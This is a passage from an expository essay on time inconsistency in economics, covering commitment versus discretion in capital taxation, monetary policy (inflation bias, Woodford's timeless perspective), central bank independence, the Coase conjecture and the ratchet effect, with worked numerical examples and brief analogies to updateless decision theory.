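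Economists therefore ask how long patents should last. A patent lasting 60% of the invention's useful life would just repay the inventor's development cost of 30 if it brought in 60% of the profit. Society would then gain 55 after development costs, compared with 45 under a permanent patent and nothing if inventors expected no protection. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to choose macroeconomic policy in the same way, by comparing rules. Their other main example was inflation.

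### Taxing what people have already built

Suppose each household has 100, which it can store or invest. If it invests, it gets 150 but must pay tax on the whole amount. It is better off investing only if it expects a tax rate below one third, since a rate of one third would leave it with exactly 100.

The government needs 60 per household. It can't tax stored goods, but it can tax wages. A wage tax discourages work, so each 1 it raises costs the household 1.5. The best plan is to tax capital at one third, or just below to make sure people invest. This raises 50, and a wage tax raises the other 10.

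Once the households have invested, a tax on their capital can no longer discourage them from investing. The government can do better by taking all 60 from capital, a rate of 40%, and leaving wages untaxed. But households that foresee this will store their goods, and the government must then raise the full 60 from wages.

| | Left from the original 100 | Cost of the wage tax | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
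| Government keeps to a capital tax of one third | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| Households expect one third, but the government takes 40% | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Households expect the higher tax and store | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The broken promise in the second row leaves every household *better* off, because the government avoids the wasteful wage tax. The title of an early paper on the subject, *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government* (Fischer, 1980), describes this kind of government well.

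The households don't go along with the deception, even though it helps everyone, because any one of them could do better still by storing its own goods while the others invested. It would keep 100 and pay no tax. As Stokey notes, the households' interests are symmetric but not identical, so they do not behave like a team.

If the government needed so much money that it had to tax wages in any case, it would go further and take all the proceeds of existing capital, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows in a model related to Fischer's.

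Tesfatsion's *Time inconsistency of benevolent government* reports Fischer's finding that the inconsistency disappears if the government uses only taxes that do not distort people's choices. In the example, the government could charge each household a flat 60, regardless of its income or wealth. Everyone would invest and end up with 90, and the government would have no reason to change its plan.

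Calvo (1978), in *On the Time Consistency of Optimal Policy in a Monetary Economy*, also assumed that every available tax distorts behavior, and found that the best monetary policy is then necessarily time-inconsistent. In his model, money takes the place of capital. A sudden rise in prices reduces the value of the cash people already hold, which works like a tax they can no longer avoid. If they expect the rise, they hold less cash. Obstfeld (2023), in *Calvo, Currencies, and Commitment*, traces the idea partly to Leonardo Auernheimer, who in 1974 described an "honest" government that would reduce the money supply to prevent such a jump in prices. Calvo showed that even a planner who cares only about the typical consumer's welfare is tempted to allow the jump.

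One remedy is to change the later government's incentives. Persson, Persson and Svensson (2006), in *Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, show that each government could choose the mix and repayment dates of the ordinary and inflation-indexed debt it leaves its successor so that a little surprise inflation would do exactly as much harm as good. The successor would then choose to carry out the original plan.

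### Re-estimating the economy

Policymakers in the 1970s usually did not know how people would respond to a new policy, so they estimated people's behavior from past data, chose the policy that looked best, and estimated again when behavior changed. Kydland and Prescott simulated this process for an investment tax credit, which reduces a firm's taxes when it invests.

In the model, demand fluctuates at random, and new capital takes two periods to become productive. The policymaker aims to keep output and investment close to their targets by varying the investment tax credit. Econometricians first measure how firms invest while the credit is constant. The policymaker then works out the best rule for varying it, wrongly assuming that firms will keep investing as before. When firms adapt to the new rule, the econometricians conclude that the economy has changed, and the process starts again.

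In one example, performance improved in the first two rounds but deteriorated after the third, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than never varying the credit. The difference was roughly equivalent to the variables being 10% off target on average. In another example, where high demand tended to be followed by low demand, the process never settled. Each new rule changed firms' behavior more than the last, and the economy fluctuated more and more widely.

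The process settled in most of Kydland and Prescott's examples, always on a policy that was consistent in their sense, meaning best at each date given the situation. In each of these cases, they found another simple rule that did better, usually substantially. The simulations show that the harm can be large, but not that it was large in any actual economy. They chose plausible values for most of the technical quantities but varied others, and they described their models as "far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations".

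Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that the public could easily see when a policymaker broke one. For example, Congress could pass rules for taxes and money that would take effect only after two years. The delay would prevent surprises by giving people time to react before a new tax begins. It offers less protection to the owner of a factory that will last twenty years, because the owner cannot take the investment back.

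Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, gave another reason for simple rules, which is that the optimal policy might be too complicated to explain to voters. They favored tax rates that stay nearly constant through booms and recessions. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that a simple rule can be worse than discretion when it prevents a useful response to an unforeseen shock.

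### When lost trust supports good policy

A government that taxes capital every year may keep its promises for fear of losing people's trust. In *Sustainable Plans*, Chari and Kehoe (1990) studied this in an infinitely repeated version of Fischer's problem. In each period, households decide how much to invest, then the government sets taxes, and then households decide how much to work. Each household is too small for its choice to affect policy. In a *sustainable plan*, the government would want to continue the plan after any history of past policies, and households always do what is best for themselves given the policies they expect.

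If there is a known last period, nobody invests, by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store game. Without a last period, investing nothing is still an equilibrium. If households never invest, the government loses nothing by planning to take all capital, and if it plans to do this, households are right not to invest. Chari and Kehoe prove that this is the worst sustainable outcome, so it is the strongest threat against a government that breaks its promise. A sequence of policies is sustainable if households would willingly go along with it, the taxes cover public spending, and the government is never better off taking the largest one-time gain and then facing the worst outcome forever.

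In the example with 100 to invest, a government that breaks its promise raises welfare from 85 to 90 once but reduces it from 85 to 10 in every later period. It should keep its promise if its discount factor is at least 1/16. In Chari and Kehoe's numerical example, the best policy is sustainable if the discount factor is at least about 0.1.

An intermediate outcome can be harder to sustain than the best one. Suppose households invested only half of their 100. Welfare would be 47.5 if the government kept to a tax of one third and 65 if it broke its promise. The government would therefore gain 17.5 by breaking its promise and would have only 37.5 per period to lose, so the discount factor would have to be at least 0.32 to sustain this outcome. Similarly, in Chari and Kehoe's example, the best policy is sustainable for discount factors between 0.1 and 0.48, but some worse policies are not, at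 least if they stay the same in every period.

This kind of trust does not require any doubt about the government's type, unlike the chain store's reputation in Kreps and Wilson's model. But the theory does not predict that trust will arise. If the government is patient, the outcome can be the best policy, no investment at all, or anything in between.

Governments also use more formal commitments. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* mentions limits on public debt, which make a future government less likely to need a punitive tax, and investment treaties that protect foreign firms. Kydland and Prescott suggested that workers who controlled a government might choose a constitution that stopped them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because the resulting increase in saving would raise wages.

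### Capital levies in practice

A *capital levy* is a one-time tax on existing wealth. A blog post from the IMF (2013) compares it to the government taking $10 overnight from $40 you left on the kitchen table. You can't avoid the tax, but you may not leave money there again, even if the government has left a note promising not to come back. A levy therefore avoids distorting people's choices only if they don't expect it and are sure it won't be repeated.

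The post draws on a survey by the economist Barry Eichengreen and concludes that capital levies have rarely raised much money. Long public debates usually preceded them, giving people time to move their wealth abroad. The only success it reports is Japan's levy after the Second World War, which an occupying power imposed.

O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, thinks this is too pessimistic. He points out that Eichengreen mostly studied levies after the First World War and left out the European ones after the Second, many of which raised much more. West Germany's rate was 50%. Earlier surveys of the postwar levies found no serious problem with the promise that they would be one-off, since people could see that the money was for the exceptional costs of war.

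There is good evidence that people move their wealth when they expect a levy, but less evidence that governments impose levies repeatedly. After the global financial crisis, Iceland and Ireland both extended wealth taxes that were supposed to be temporary, as Kydland and Prescott might have expected. Both governments then faced a backlash, and the taxes expired soon afterwards. O'Donovan doubts that democratic governments are generally tempted to tax the wealthy, because such taxes are often unpopular. The simple models leave out this kind of resistance because all their households are identical and all benefit from a surprise tax on capital.

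## Inflation: rules and discretion in monetary policy

Kydland and Prescott also applied their argument to a central bank that chooses the inflation rate after people have formed expectations about it. Wages, prices and loans already reflect those expectations, so the bank can gain from a surprise, much as a government can gain from a sudden tax on factories.

They assumed that the bank can lower unemployment only by creating more inflation than people expect. Otherwise unemployment stays at its *natural rate*, the level that results when people forecast inflation correctly. Unexpected inflation can lower unemployment if firms set wages and prices before they know how strong demand will be.

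### Two percent inflation for nothing

Suppose each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The bank would like inflation to be zero and unemployment to be 2 points below its natural rate. If inflation is π and people expected πᵉ, the bank's loss is

π² + (2 − (π − πᵉ))²

The second term is the squared gap between unemployment and the bank's target. If the bank takes πᵉ as given, its best choice is π = 1 + πᵉ/2. It chooses 1% if people expect zero, and 1.5% if they expect 1%. People who understand this will expect 2%, because that is the only expected rate the bank would itself choose.

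| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank surprises people who expect zero | 0% | 1% | 1 point below natural rate | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Binding rule of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | Natural rate | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Discretion | 2% | 2% | Natural rate | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Discretion produces 2% inflation, which economists call the *inflation bias*, and no fall in unemployment. Once people expect 2%, the bank can't solve the problem by delivering zero inflation, because unemployment would rise to 2 points above its natural rate and the loss would be 16. A binding rule halves the loss from 8 to 4, but the bank would still be tempted to create surprise inflation, which would halve the loss again. The philosopher John Broome later compared this situation to Newcomb's problem.

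The bank's wish for lower unemployment need not conflict with the public interest. Barro and Gordon (1983) point out in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that income taxes and unemployment benefits can discourage work, so everyone might gain from more employment. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each extra percentage point of surprise inflation cut the debt's real value by about $10 billion, more than the $8 billion the Federal Reserve raised that year by creating money.

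### Keeping a promise for fear of losing trust

Barro and Gordon asked whether a central bank's concern for its reputation could replace a binding rule. In their model, people trust the bank to follow its rule as long as inflation in the last period was what they expected. Otherwise, they expect the discretionary rate for one period and then trust the bank again.

In the example above, surprise inflation reduces the bank's loss from 4 to 2 now but raises it from 4 to 8 in the next period. The bank will therefore keep inflation at zero if it gives the next period's loss at least half as much weight as this period's.

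Barro and Gordon's own numbers are less favorable to the rule, because they assume that every extra point of surprise inflation is equally valuable. In their model, the bank's cost is

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Under discretion, inflation is b/a. If a is 1 and b is 2, inflation is 2% and the loss is 2. Under a rule of zero inflation, the loss is 0. If the bank surprises people who expect zero inflation, the loss is −2. A surprise therefore lowers the loss by 2 now and raises it by 2 in the next period. Since the bank cares somewhat less about the next period, it would break the rule.

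It would keep a less ambitious rule. Let r be the inflation rate that the rule prescribes, and let q be the bank's discount factor. Breaking the rule gains ½(2 − r)² now and costs q · ½(4 − r²) later. These are equal when

r = 2(1 − q)/(1 + q)

The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is about 0.11% if q is 0.9, and about 0.67% if q is 0.5. Barro and Gordon describe the outcome as a weighted average of the outcomes under discretion and under the ideal rule. They also predict higher inflation whenever surprises become more valuable, for example during a war.

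The model allows other outcomes, including one in which people always expect 2% and the bank always delivers it. A bank in that position cannot earn trust by lowering inflation, because nothing in the model makes people respond when it does. In *Expectations, Credibility, and Time-Consistent Monetary Policy*, Ireland (1998) attributes the many possible outcomes to the assumption of rational expectations. He restricts how people form expectations, so that a bank can gain credibility by keeping to a lower-inflation policy even when this hurts the economy in the short run.

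Reputation also depends on what people can observe. Stokey describes a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a central bank can either fix its exchange rate, which everyone sees, or control the growth of money, which people can only infer from inflation. If it controls money growth, people can mistake bad luck for a broken promise, so they sometimes punish a bank that has done nothing wrong. A bank that could commit would choose whichever method controlled inflation more precisely, but one that cannot commit may prefer the exchange rate even if it is somewhat less precise.

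### The older case for rules

Economists had argued for monetary rules long before 1977, mainly because they doubted how much officials knew. In the 1930s Henry Simons argued that businesses could not plan if they had to guess what the monetary authorities would do next. He wanted a simple public rule, such as keeping the price level stable. Milton Friedman later proposed that the money supply should grow at a constant rate, stressing how little policymakers knew about when their actions would take effect.

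The inflation bias is the reason to bind a central bank to a steady policy. Ignorance is a reason to follow such a policy, but a bank that knows its own limits could do so every year at its own discretion.

Stokey thinks the older argument for rules, that governments are sometimes misguided or shortsighted, deserves a revival. She suspects that incompetence and pressure from interest groups cause many of the largest policy mistakes. In her model, farsighted and shortsighted governments take office at random, and a well-designed rule tightly restricts the shortsighted ones but changes the farsighted ones' policy only a little. However, a rule is useful only if officials follow it. Fischer notes in *Rules versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* that the gold standard's rules were vague and that central banks did not keep to them.

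### A shock and a promise

In more recent models, firms change their prices only occasionally, so a firm that sets a price today also considers future inflation. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, uses the standard equation

πₜ = β · Eₜπₜ₊₁ + κxₜ + uₜ

Here πₜ is inflation, Eₜπₜ₊₁ is the inflation people expect in the next period, and β is a discount factor slightly below 1. The *output gap* xₜ is the difference between actual output and its natural level, and κ measures how strongly it affects prices. The last term, uₜ, is a *cost shock* that raises prices for other reasons. The bank's loss in each period is

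πₜ² + λ(xₜ − x*)²

where x* is the output gap it would like and λ is how much it cares about output.

Suppose that κ and λ are both ½ and that discounting is negligible, so β is 1. The bank targets natural output, so x* is zero and there is no inflation bias. A cost shock of 3 hits the economy for one period.

| | Inflation under discretion | Output gap under discretion | Inflation under commitment | Output gap under commitment |
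|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 (shock) | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Period 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

A bank with discretion returns to zero inflation and natural output as soon as the shock has passed, and its total loss is 6. A bank that can commit promises that the slump will fade gradually and that prices will fall for a while. Firms that expect this raise their prices less during the shock, so the bank can reduce inflation with a smaller slump, and its total loss is 4.5.

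But by period 2, the promise has already had its effect. If the bank broke it and people expected natural output and zero inflation from then on, its remaining loss would be zero. Keeping the promise would add 1.125 to its loss. The bank is like the woman who pays $100 in Counterfactual Mugging, except that the bank has already benefited.

Economists call this second drawback of discretion the *stabilization bias*. It comes from the bank's response to shocks, so it remains even if the bank does not want to push unemployment below its natural rate.

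### Acting as if one had committed long ago

Suppose now that there are no shocks, but that the bank would like output to be 2 points above its natural level, so x* is 2. It announces a plan today and can bind itself to it. Woodford's formulas give these inflation rates:

| | Discretion | Commitment starting today | Timeless perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Period 2 | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
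| Period 3 | 2% | 0.25% | 0% |
| Much later | 2% | Almost 0% | 0% |

The commitment plan begins with some inflation because people formed their expectations about period 1 before the plan existed. Inflation in that period raises output, and the bank no longer has to consider its effect on earlier periods. Inflation in period 2 would also raise output, but people would foresee it in period 1, making it harder to combine high output with low inflation then. Under the plan, the bank therefore takes advantage of people's existing expectations in period 1 and commits never to do so again.

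If the bank drew up a new plan in period 2, it would again choose 1% for the first period of that plan. *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?* calls the commitment plan "strategically incoherent" for this reason.

Woodford proposed a different standard in 1999. A policy is optimal from a *timeless perspective* if the bank would have been willing to commit to it at some point in the distant past. A bank choosing that long ago would have considered how today's inflation affected expectations in every earlier period. The bank should therefore follow the later part of the commitment plan from the start, rather than treat today as a special first period.

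Sauer (2010), in *Discretion Rather Than Rules?*, sets out the three rules side by side. With a general output target, they are:

Discretion: πₜ = −(λ/κ)(xₜ − x*) in every period

Commitment: the same in the first period, then πₜ = −(λ/κ)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

Timeless perspective: πₜ = −(λ/κ)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) in every period

The bank compares output with its target under discretion, but with last period's output under the timeless rule, to keep track of the promises it would have made. Discretion and commitment use the same rule in the first period, but their results differ because people have different expectations about later periods. In the example, discretion gives 2% inflation with output at its natural level, while the commitment plan begins with 1% inflation and output 1 point above that level.

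Woodford's main practical argument for timeless policy is that central banks keep learning. A bank will revise its model of the economy over time, and it would be absurd to hold it to a plan based on a model it no longer believes. But if the bank can start afresh after each revision, it will create a burst of inflation each time. People will come to expect these bursts, and the bank could use any trivial revision as an excuse for another. A commitment that lasts only until the next revision is then no better than discretion. A bank that chooses a timeless policy after every revision avoids this problem, because a trivial revision leaves its policy unchanged.

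The bank also doesn't have to write down in advance what it would do in every situation. At each meeting, it can look for a path of interest rates for which its forecasts of inflation and output satisfy the timeless rule in every future period. Dennis reports in *When is Discretion Superior to Timeless Perspective Policymaking?* (2010) that Norway's central bank has used the timeless perspective to produce its published interest-rate forecasts.

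Woodford's approach is the closest economic parallel to updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows UDT pays the $100 although it never promised to, and Woodford's central bank keeps inflation at zero although no earlier commitment binds it. Both follow the policy they would have chosen at an earlier point, and both give up a gain available now.

A UDT agent ignores more than Woodford's central bank does. The agent judges policies by the beliefs it held before its observations, while the bank uses its latest model of the economy and gives up only the chance to exploit expectations that people have already formed. The bank also has a reputational reason for this restraint, because people who see it exploit their expectations once may expect it to do so again. Under UDT, an agent should keep to its policy even if nobody would ever find out what it did, provided the policy was best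 from the start.

### Worse from where the bank stands

The timeless rule can require a bank to keep a promise that it never made. Suppose the earlier bank, which is content with natural output, adopts the rule just after a slump in which output was 2 points below its natural level, and there is no shock now. A bank with discretion would go straight to natural output and zero inflation, with no loss. The timeless rule requires prices to fall by 1% while output is still 1 point too low, then by half as much in the next period, and so on, for a total loss of 2.

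In return, the bank's average loss from each later shock of 3 will fall from 6 to 4.5. The reduction over two such shocks would more than offset the initial loss if the bank cared equally about all periods. If it cares much less about the future, or if shocks are small, it might do better to stay with discretion.

Dennis calculated how large this problem could be in a model with more realistic numbers. Full commitment improved the bank's results by 4.3% over discretion. But if the previous output gap was more than about half a percentage point in either direction, the timeless rule did worse than discretion from then on, which would give the bank a reason to abandon the rule.

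Dennis also averaged over the output gaps that the bank might inherit, so that the result would not depend on one starting point. Discretion still did better in some cases, mainly when inflation responded only weakly to output or when the bank cared a lot about output. If inflation responds weakly, the bank has to cause large swings in output to control it, and under the timeless rule it must then prolong large slumps and booms from the past. The advantage of discretion was sometimes small.

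Sauer found similar results when he averaged over all possible states of the economy. He also proved that discretion is better if people care little enough about the future, as long as prices are not fully flexible and the bank gives some weight to output. Expectations then have little effect on today's prices, so the bank gains less from making a promise. By contrast, *Timeless perspective vs. discretionary monetary policy in forward-looking models* reports that the timeless rule did at least as well as discretion on average in every case it examined.

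Another group of critics accept the idea of a permanent rule but think Woodford chose the wrong one. Andrew Blake, Christian Jensen and Bennett McCallum proposed

πₜ = −(λ/κ)(xₜ − βxₜ₋₁)

Since β is slightly below 1, this rule gives a little less weight to the past. It responds less well to later shocks but causes a smaller loss at the start, and its average loss across all possible states of the economy is lower. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* formally justifies rules of this kind.

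Woodford replies that this rule is not the best one from the bank's actual position either. The best rule from that position depends on the last output gap, so a bank that chose it would want a different rule at its next review. His critics avoid this only by imagining that the bank doesn't know its current situation, as if it were behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". But if the bank may imagine its starting point, it could equally well assume that the last output gap was zero, and it would then choose the timeless rule. He adds that the two rules are nearly the same because β is close to 1.

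This reply seems fair, but it also shows that "the policy one would have chosen long ago" is not fully defined until we specify what the bank would have known and how its situation would have looked. Dennis (2001) had already shown in *Pre-commitment, the Timeless Perspective, and Policymaking from Behind a Veil of Uncertainty* that a model can have more than one timelessly optimal policy. UDT has the same difficulty when it is unclear which prior beliefs an agent should use.

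### Do independent central banks keep inflation lower?

Many governments have tried to reduce inflation by giving their central banks independence from politicians. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. They found little sign that political control affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment. Their well-known inflation chart uses averages for 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

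This fits the simple model, in which discretion raises inflation without reducing unemployment, but it does not show that independence caused the difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports several criticisms of such studies. Independence may be only the immediate cause of low inflation, since something else must explain why a country chose it. Researchers also have to turn legal provisions into scores, and some mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. *Central bank independence and inflation performance* finds that the exchange-rate system, the structure of the labor market and the bank's regulatory duties also help explain differences in inflation.

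In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) studied what happened when countries made their central banks more independent. They expected little change where courts and legislatures already restrained politicians, because inflation there was usually low, as it was in Britain before the Bank of England became independent. They also expected little change where politicians could ignore the law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more independence in 1995, but this did little to restrain the government's later monetary policy.

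The evidence broadly agreed. Inflation fell after reforms mainly in countries with moderate limits on politicians, though the difference between them and countries with weak limits was not statistically clear. In some of the countries where inflation fell, government spending rose, perhaps because politicians had found another way to reward their supporters. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against strong causal conclusions, because governments often made central banks independent as part of a larger effort against inflation. Argentina, for example, tied its currency to the dollar at about the same time.

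Even clear evidence that independence lowers inflation would not confirm the theory of inflation bias. An independent bank with the same goals as the government in the example would face the same temptation and choose 2%. In the model, independence helps only if it changes the bank's goals or lets the bank keep its promises. Kenneth Rogoff, for instance, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Independence could also lower inflation for a simpler reason, by protecting the bank from politicians who want cheap credit before an election.

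McCallum and Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, both doubted that central bankers give in to the temptation. McCallum argued in the 1990s that a bank that understands the problem can stop trying to surprise people, since it knows they will come to expect its surprises. Blinder said the model's central banker did not match his experience at the Federal Reserve, where he and his colleagues aimed for the natural rate of unemployment, not a lower rate.

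If the bank targets the natural rate, as Blinder argues, the simple model has no inflation bias. The bank's best choice is then half the inflation people expect, so zero is the only forecast it would fulfil. But the stabilization bias remains, because such a bank can still benefit from promises about how it will respond to shocks. McCallum's advice is close to UDT, since he thinks a bank can follow the better policy without being bound to it. A bank that cares only about what happens from now on would still need a reason to follow it, such as its reputation.

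### Zero interest rates and the return of inflation

Promises matter most when a central bank has already cut interest rates to zero, because it can then do little else to help the economy than change what people expect about the future. Woodford describes a crisis in which interest rates would have to be negative to keep output at its natural level. A bank with discretion returns to zero inflation as soon as the crisis ends. People foresee this, so prices and output fall sharply while the crisis lasts. If the bank can commit to a policy, it promises a temporary boom and some extra inflation afterwards, which encourages people to spend during the crisis. In a simulated crisis lasting 15 quarters, the best policy kept interest rates at zero for about a year after the crisis ended.

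When interest rates are at zero, it matters how the bank states its rule. In normal times, the timeless rule is equivalent to keeping the price level, adjusted for the output gap, at a constant target. If the bank misses this target because interest rates are at zero, it must later allow extra inflation to catch up. A bank that applies the inflation version of the rule to each new period leaves past misses uncorrected. Woodford finds that the price-level version comes much closer to the best policy.

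The Federal Reserve adopted a milder form of this idea in August 2020. After a period of inflation below its 2% target, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2%, so that the average would be about 2%. Inflation then rose well above the target, and US consumer prices increased by 9.1% in the year to June 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022 and had brought them above 5% by mid-2023. By the end of that year, inflation was below 4%, and unemployment was still low.

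The pandemic-era inflation surge is weak evidence for the inflation bias. In the simple model, people expect the inflation that discretion produces, but most forecasters and central bankers did not foresee it. The Federal Reserve responded slowly but then raised interest rates quickly despite the risk of a recession. Supply problems and government spending during the pandemic are more plausible explanations than an attempt to push unemployment below its natural rate.

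The Federal Reserve's response also differed from the timeless rule, which would have required the price level to return to its earlier path if the surge came from a temporary cost shock. The Federal Reserve tried to bring inflation back to 2%, but not to reverse the price increases. In August 2025 it dropped the policy of making up for low inflation and returned to a more ordinary inflation target.

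In the same month, President Trump, who had long demanded lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations about her mortgages. She denied the allegations, and a court let her stay in office while she challenged the dismissal. In January 2026 the chair, Jerome Powell, said the Justice Department had threatened him with criminal charges over his testimony about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring the bank over interest rates. If people think a president can replace or intimidate the officials who set interest rates, they have less reason to believe those officials' promises about future inflation.

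## The seller who will cut the price: limited commitment in contracts

A monopolist that sells a long-lasting product has a problem much like the central bank's. Customers decide whether to buy today partly by guessing tomorrow's price. Once the most eager customers have bought, the seller can make more money by cutting the price for the rest.

In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase asked what price the sole owner of a good that never wears out would charge. His example was an owner of all the land in the United States. After selling some at the most profitable single price, she would still have land left and could gain by selling more at a slightly lower price. Buyers who foresaw this would wait for the price to fall. Coase argued that if she could cut the price quickly enough, she would have to charge close to the competitive price from the start. Economists call this the *Coase conjecture*.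 McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, describe the seller as competing with "future incarnations of herself".

### Two chances to sell

Suppose the seller has no costs and buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are two periods, and a gain in period 2 is worth 90% as much to everyone as the same gain in period 1.

If the seller can commit, she charges 0.5 in both periods. Half of the buyers buy immediately, and she earns 0.25. Stokey proved in 1979 that no other sequence of prices would earn more. But by period 2, the remaining buyers all have values below 0.5, and the best price to charge them is 0.25. A buyer who values the good at 0.6 would gain 0.1 by paying 0.5 now, or 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 by waiting to pay 0.25. He therefore waits unless he trusts the seller to keep the price at 0.5.

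To find out what happens when nobody trusts her, let w be the lowest value of anyone who buys in period 1. In period 2 she will charge w/2. The buyer with value w must be indifferent between buying now and waiting, so

w − p₁ = 0.9(w − w/2), which gives p₁ = 0.55w

Her total profit is 0.55w(1 − w) + 0.9 · w²/4, which is largest when w is about 0.846.

| | Price in period 1 | Price in period 2 | Profit |
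|---|---|---|---|
| Seller can commit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Buyers trust her, but she cuts the price | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.306 |
| Seller cannot commit | 0.465 | 0.423 | 0.233 |

The seller loses by being unable to commit, but her customers gain because more of them get the good and they pay less for it. A seller who followed updateless decision theory would keep the price at 0.5 even without a binding commitment, and would earn 0.25 if buyers knew she would do this.

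### Cutting the price faster

The loss is small here partly because the seller has no third chance to cut the price. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through longer versions with the same discount factor, and profit falls to about 0.154 with ten periods and 0.120 with 200.

Now suppose there is no last period. In an equilibrium that Stokey found for this case, the opening price is

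√(1 − δ) / (1 + √(1 − δ))

where δ is the discount factor from one price to the next, and profit is half the opening price. If a year's delay costs people 10% of any gain, the results are:

| How often the seller can change the price | Opening price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| Once a month | 0.086 | 0.043 |
| Once a day | 0.017 | 0.008 |

Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, imagine someone selling mineral water at its source, who can pump it freely and change her price at will. She cannot charge each customer nearly as much as he is willing to pay by starting high and moving rapidly through the lower prices, because even the keenest customer loses very little by waiting if low prices come quickly. The paper confirms Coase's conjecture for equilibria in which buyers' decisions depend only on the current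 price, not earlier ones.

### When the price holds up

If every buyer values the good at more than it costs to make, the price falls only to the lowest of those values. In an example from Gul and colleagues, half of the buyers value the good at 3 and half at 1, production is free, and the discount factor is ½. The seller charges 2 and then 1. The buyers who value the good at 3 accept the price of 2 because a gain of 1 now is worth as much to them as a gain of 2 one period later. If buyers were more patient, the opening price would be closer to 1, but never below 1, because the seller can always sell to everyone at that price.

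If some buyers' values are barely above cost, the seller may earn much more than Coase predicted. In 1989 Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere found equilibria in which she earns nearly the full monopoly profit. She keeps the price high because an unexpected cut would lead buyers to expect very low prices from then on. This is a form of reputation, like that of the government that fears losing investors' trust. The theory does not predict that reputation will arise in either case.

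McAfee and Wiseman found a more dependable obstacle. Selling quickly takes staff or machinery, and even the owner of all that land would have to hire and train agents. Near the end, when few buyers remain, it is not worth paying even a tiny amount to sell to them faster. Buyers can therefore be sure that sales will stay slow then and, by backward induction, from the beginning. Suppose the seller can change her price very often and the lowest value among buyers is only just above cost. She would earn almost nothing if extra capacity were free, but if it has any cost, however small, she earns at least 29.8% of the monopoly profit.

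The number of buyers matters too. In the standard model, each buyer is too small for the seller to notice whether he has bought. EconPort, an online economics handbook, describes a model with a limited number of buyers, in which the seller can follow a "Pacman strategy" of charging each buyer in turn the most he will pay, starting with the keenest. The keenest buyer has no reason to wait if he knows that the price will not fall until he has bought. The seller can then earn more than the usual monopoly profit. She can also make a profit in some equilibria if the good wears out, according to *Depreciation Erodes the Coase Conjecture*.

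### Leases and guarantees

Coase suggested that the monopolist could lease the good or make it less durable. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) adds a money-back guarantee, which discourages price cuts. Suppose the seller charges 0.5 in period 1 and promises to refund the difference if she ever charges less. A cut to 0.4 would bring in 0.04 from new buyers but cost her 0.05 in refunds. Any other cut would also lose money.

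Leasing also restores the full profit in the two-period example. Someone who buys in period 2 gets 90% of the benefit of buying in period 1, so using the good in period 1 alone is worth 10% of its value. The seller can charge 0.05 for period 1 and 0.5 for everything after it. Half of the customers pay each time, and she earns 0.025 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.25. She has no reason to cut the price in period 2, because she gets the good back and faces the same range of customers as in period 1.

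But this works only if she can't tell her customers apart. If she can, she will offer a discount in period 2 to anyone who did not lease in period 1, because their values must be low. Some people who would otherwise have leased in period 1 will then wait for the discount.

### Good work and higher targets

A worker on performance pay has a similar reason to hold back. If she does well this year, her employer learns that she finds the work easy and can demand more next year for the same money. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) calls the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning.

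Suppose a firm hires a worker for two years but can offer terms for only one year at a time. Each unit she makes is worth 1 to the firm. She is equally likely to be able or ordinary, and only she knows which. She can make 7 or 10 units a year, at the following cost to her in effort:

| | 7 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Able worker | 1 | 3 |
| Ordinary worker | 3 | 6.5 |

If the job lasted only one year, the firm would do best to offer a choice between pay of 3 for making 7 units and pay of 5 for making 10. An ordinary worker would make 7, and her pay would just cover her effort. An able worker would make 10 and gain 2, the same as she could get by pretending to be ordinary. The firm would earn 4 from an ordinary worker and 5 from an able one.

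When the job lasts two years, an able worker will not make 10 units in year 1 on these terms. If she did, the firm would know she was able and would offer her only 3 for 10 units in year 2, leaving her with no gain that year. If she makes 7 units in year 1 instead, she can gain 2 each year.

If the firm paid more for 10 units, any offer that attracted able workers would attract ordinary ones too. To make an able worker reveal herself, it would have to pay at least 4 for the extra three units, 2 to cover her effort and 2 to make up for the advantage she would lose in year 2. An ordinary worker would make those units for anything over 3.5 and then quit before year 2.

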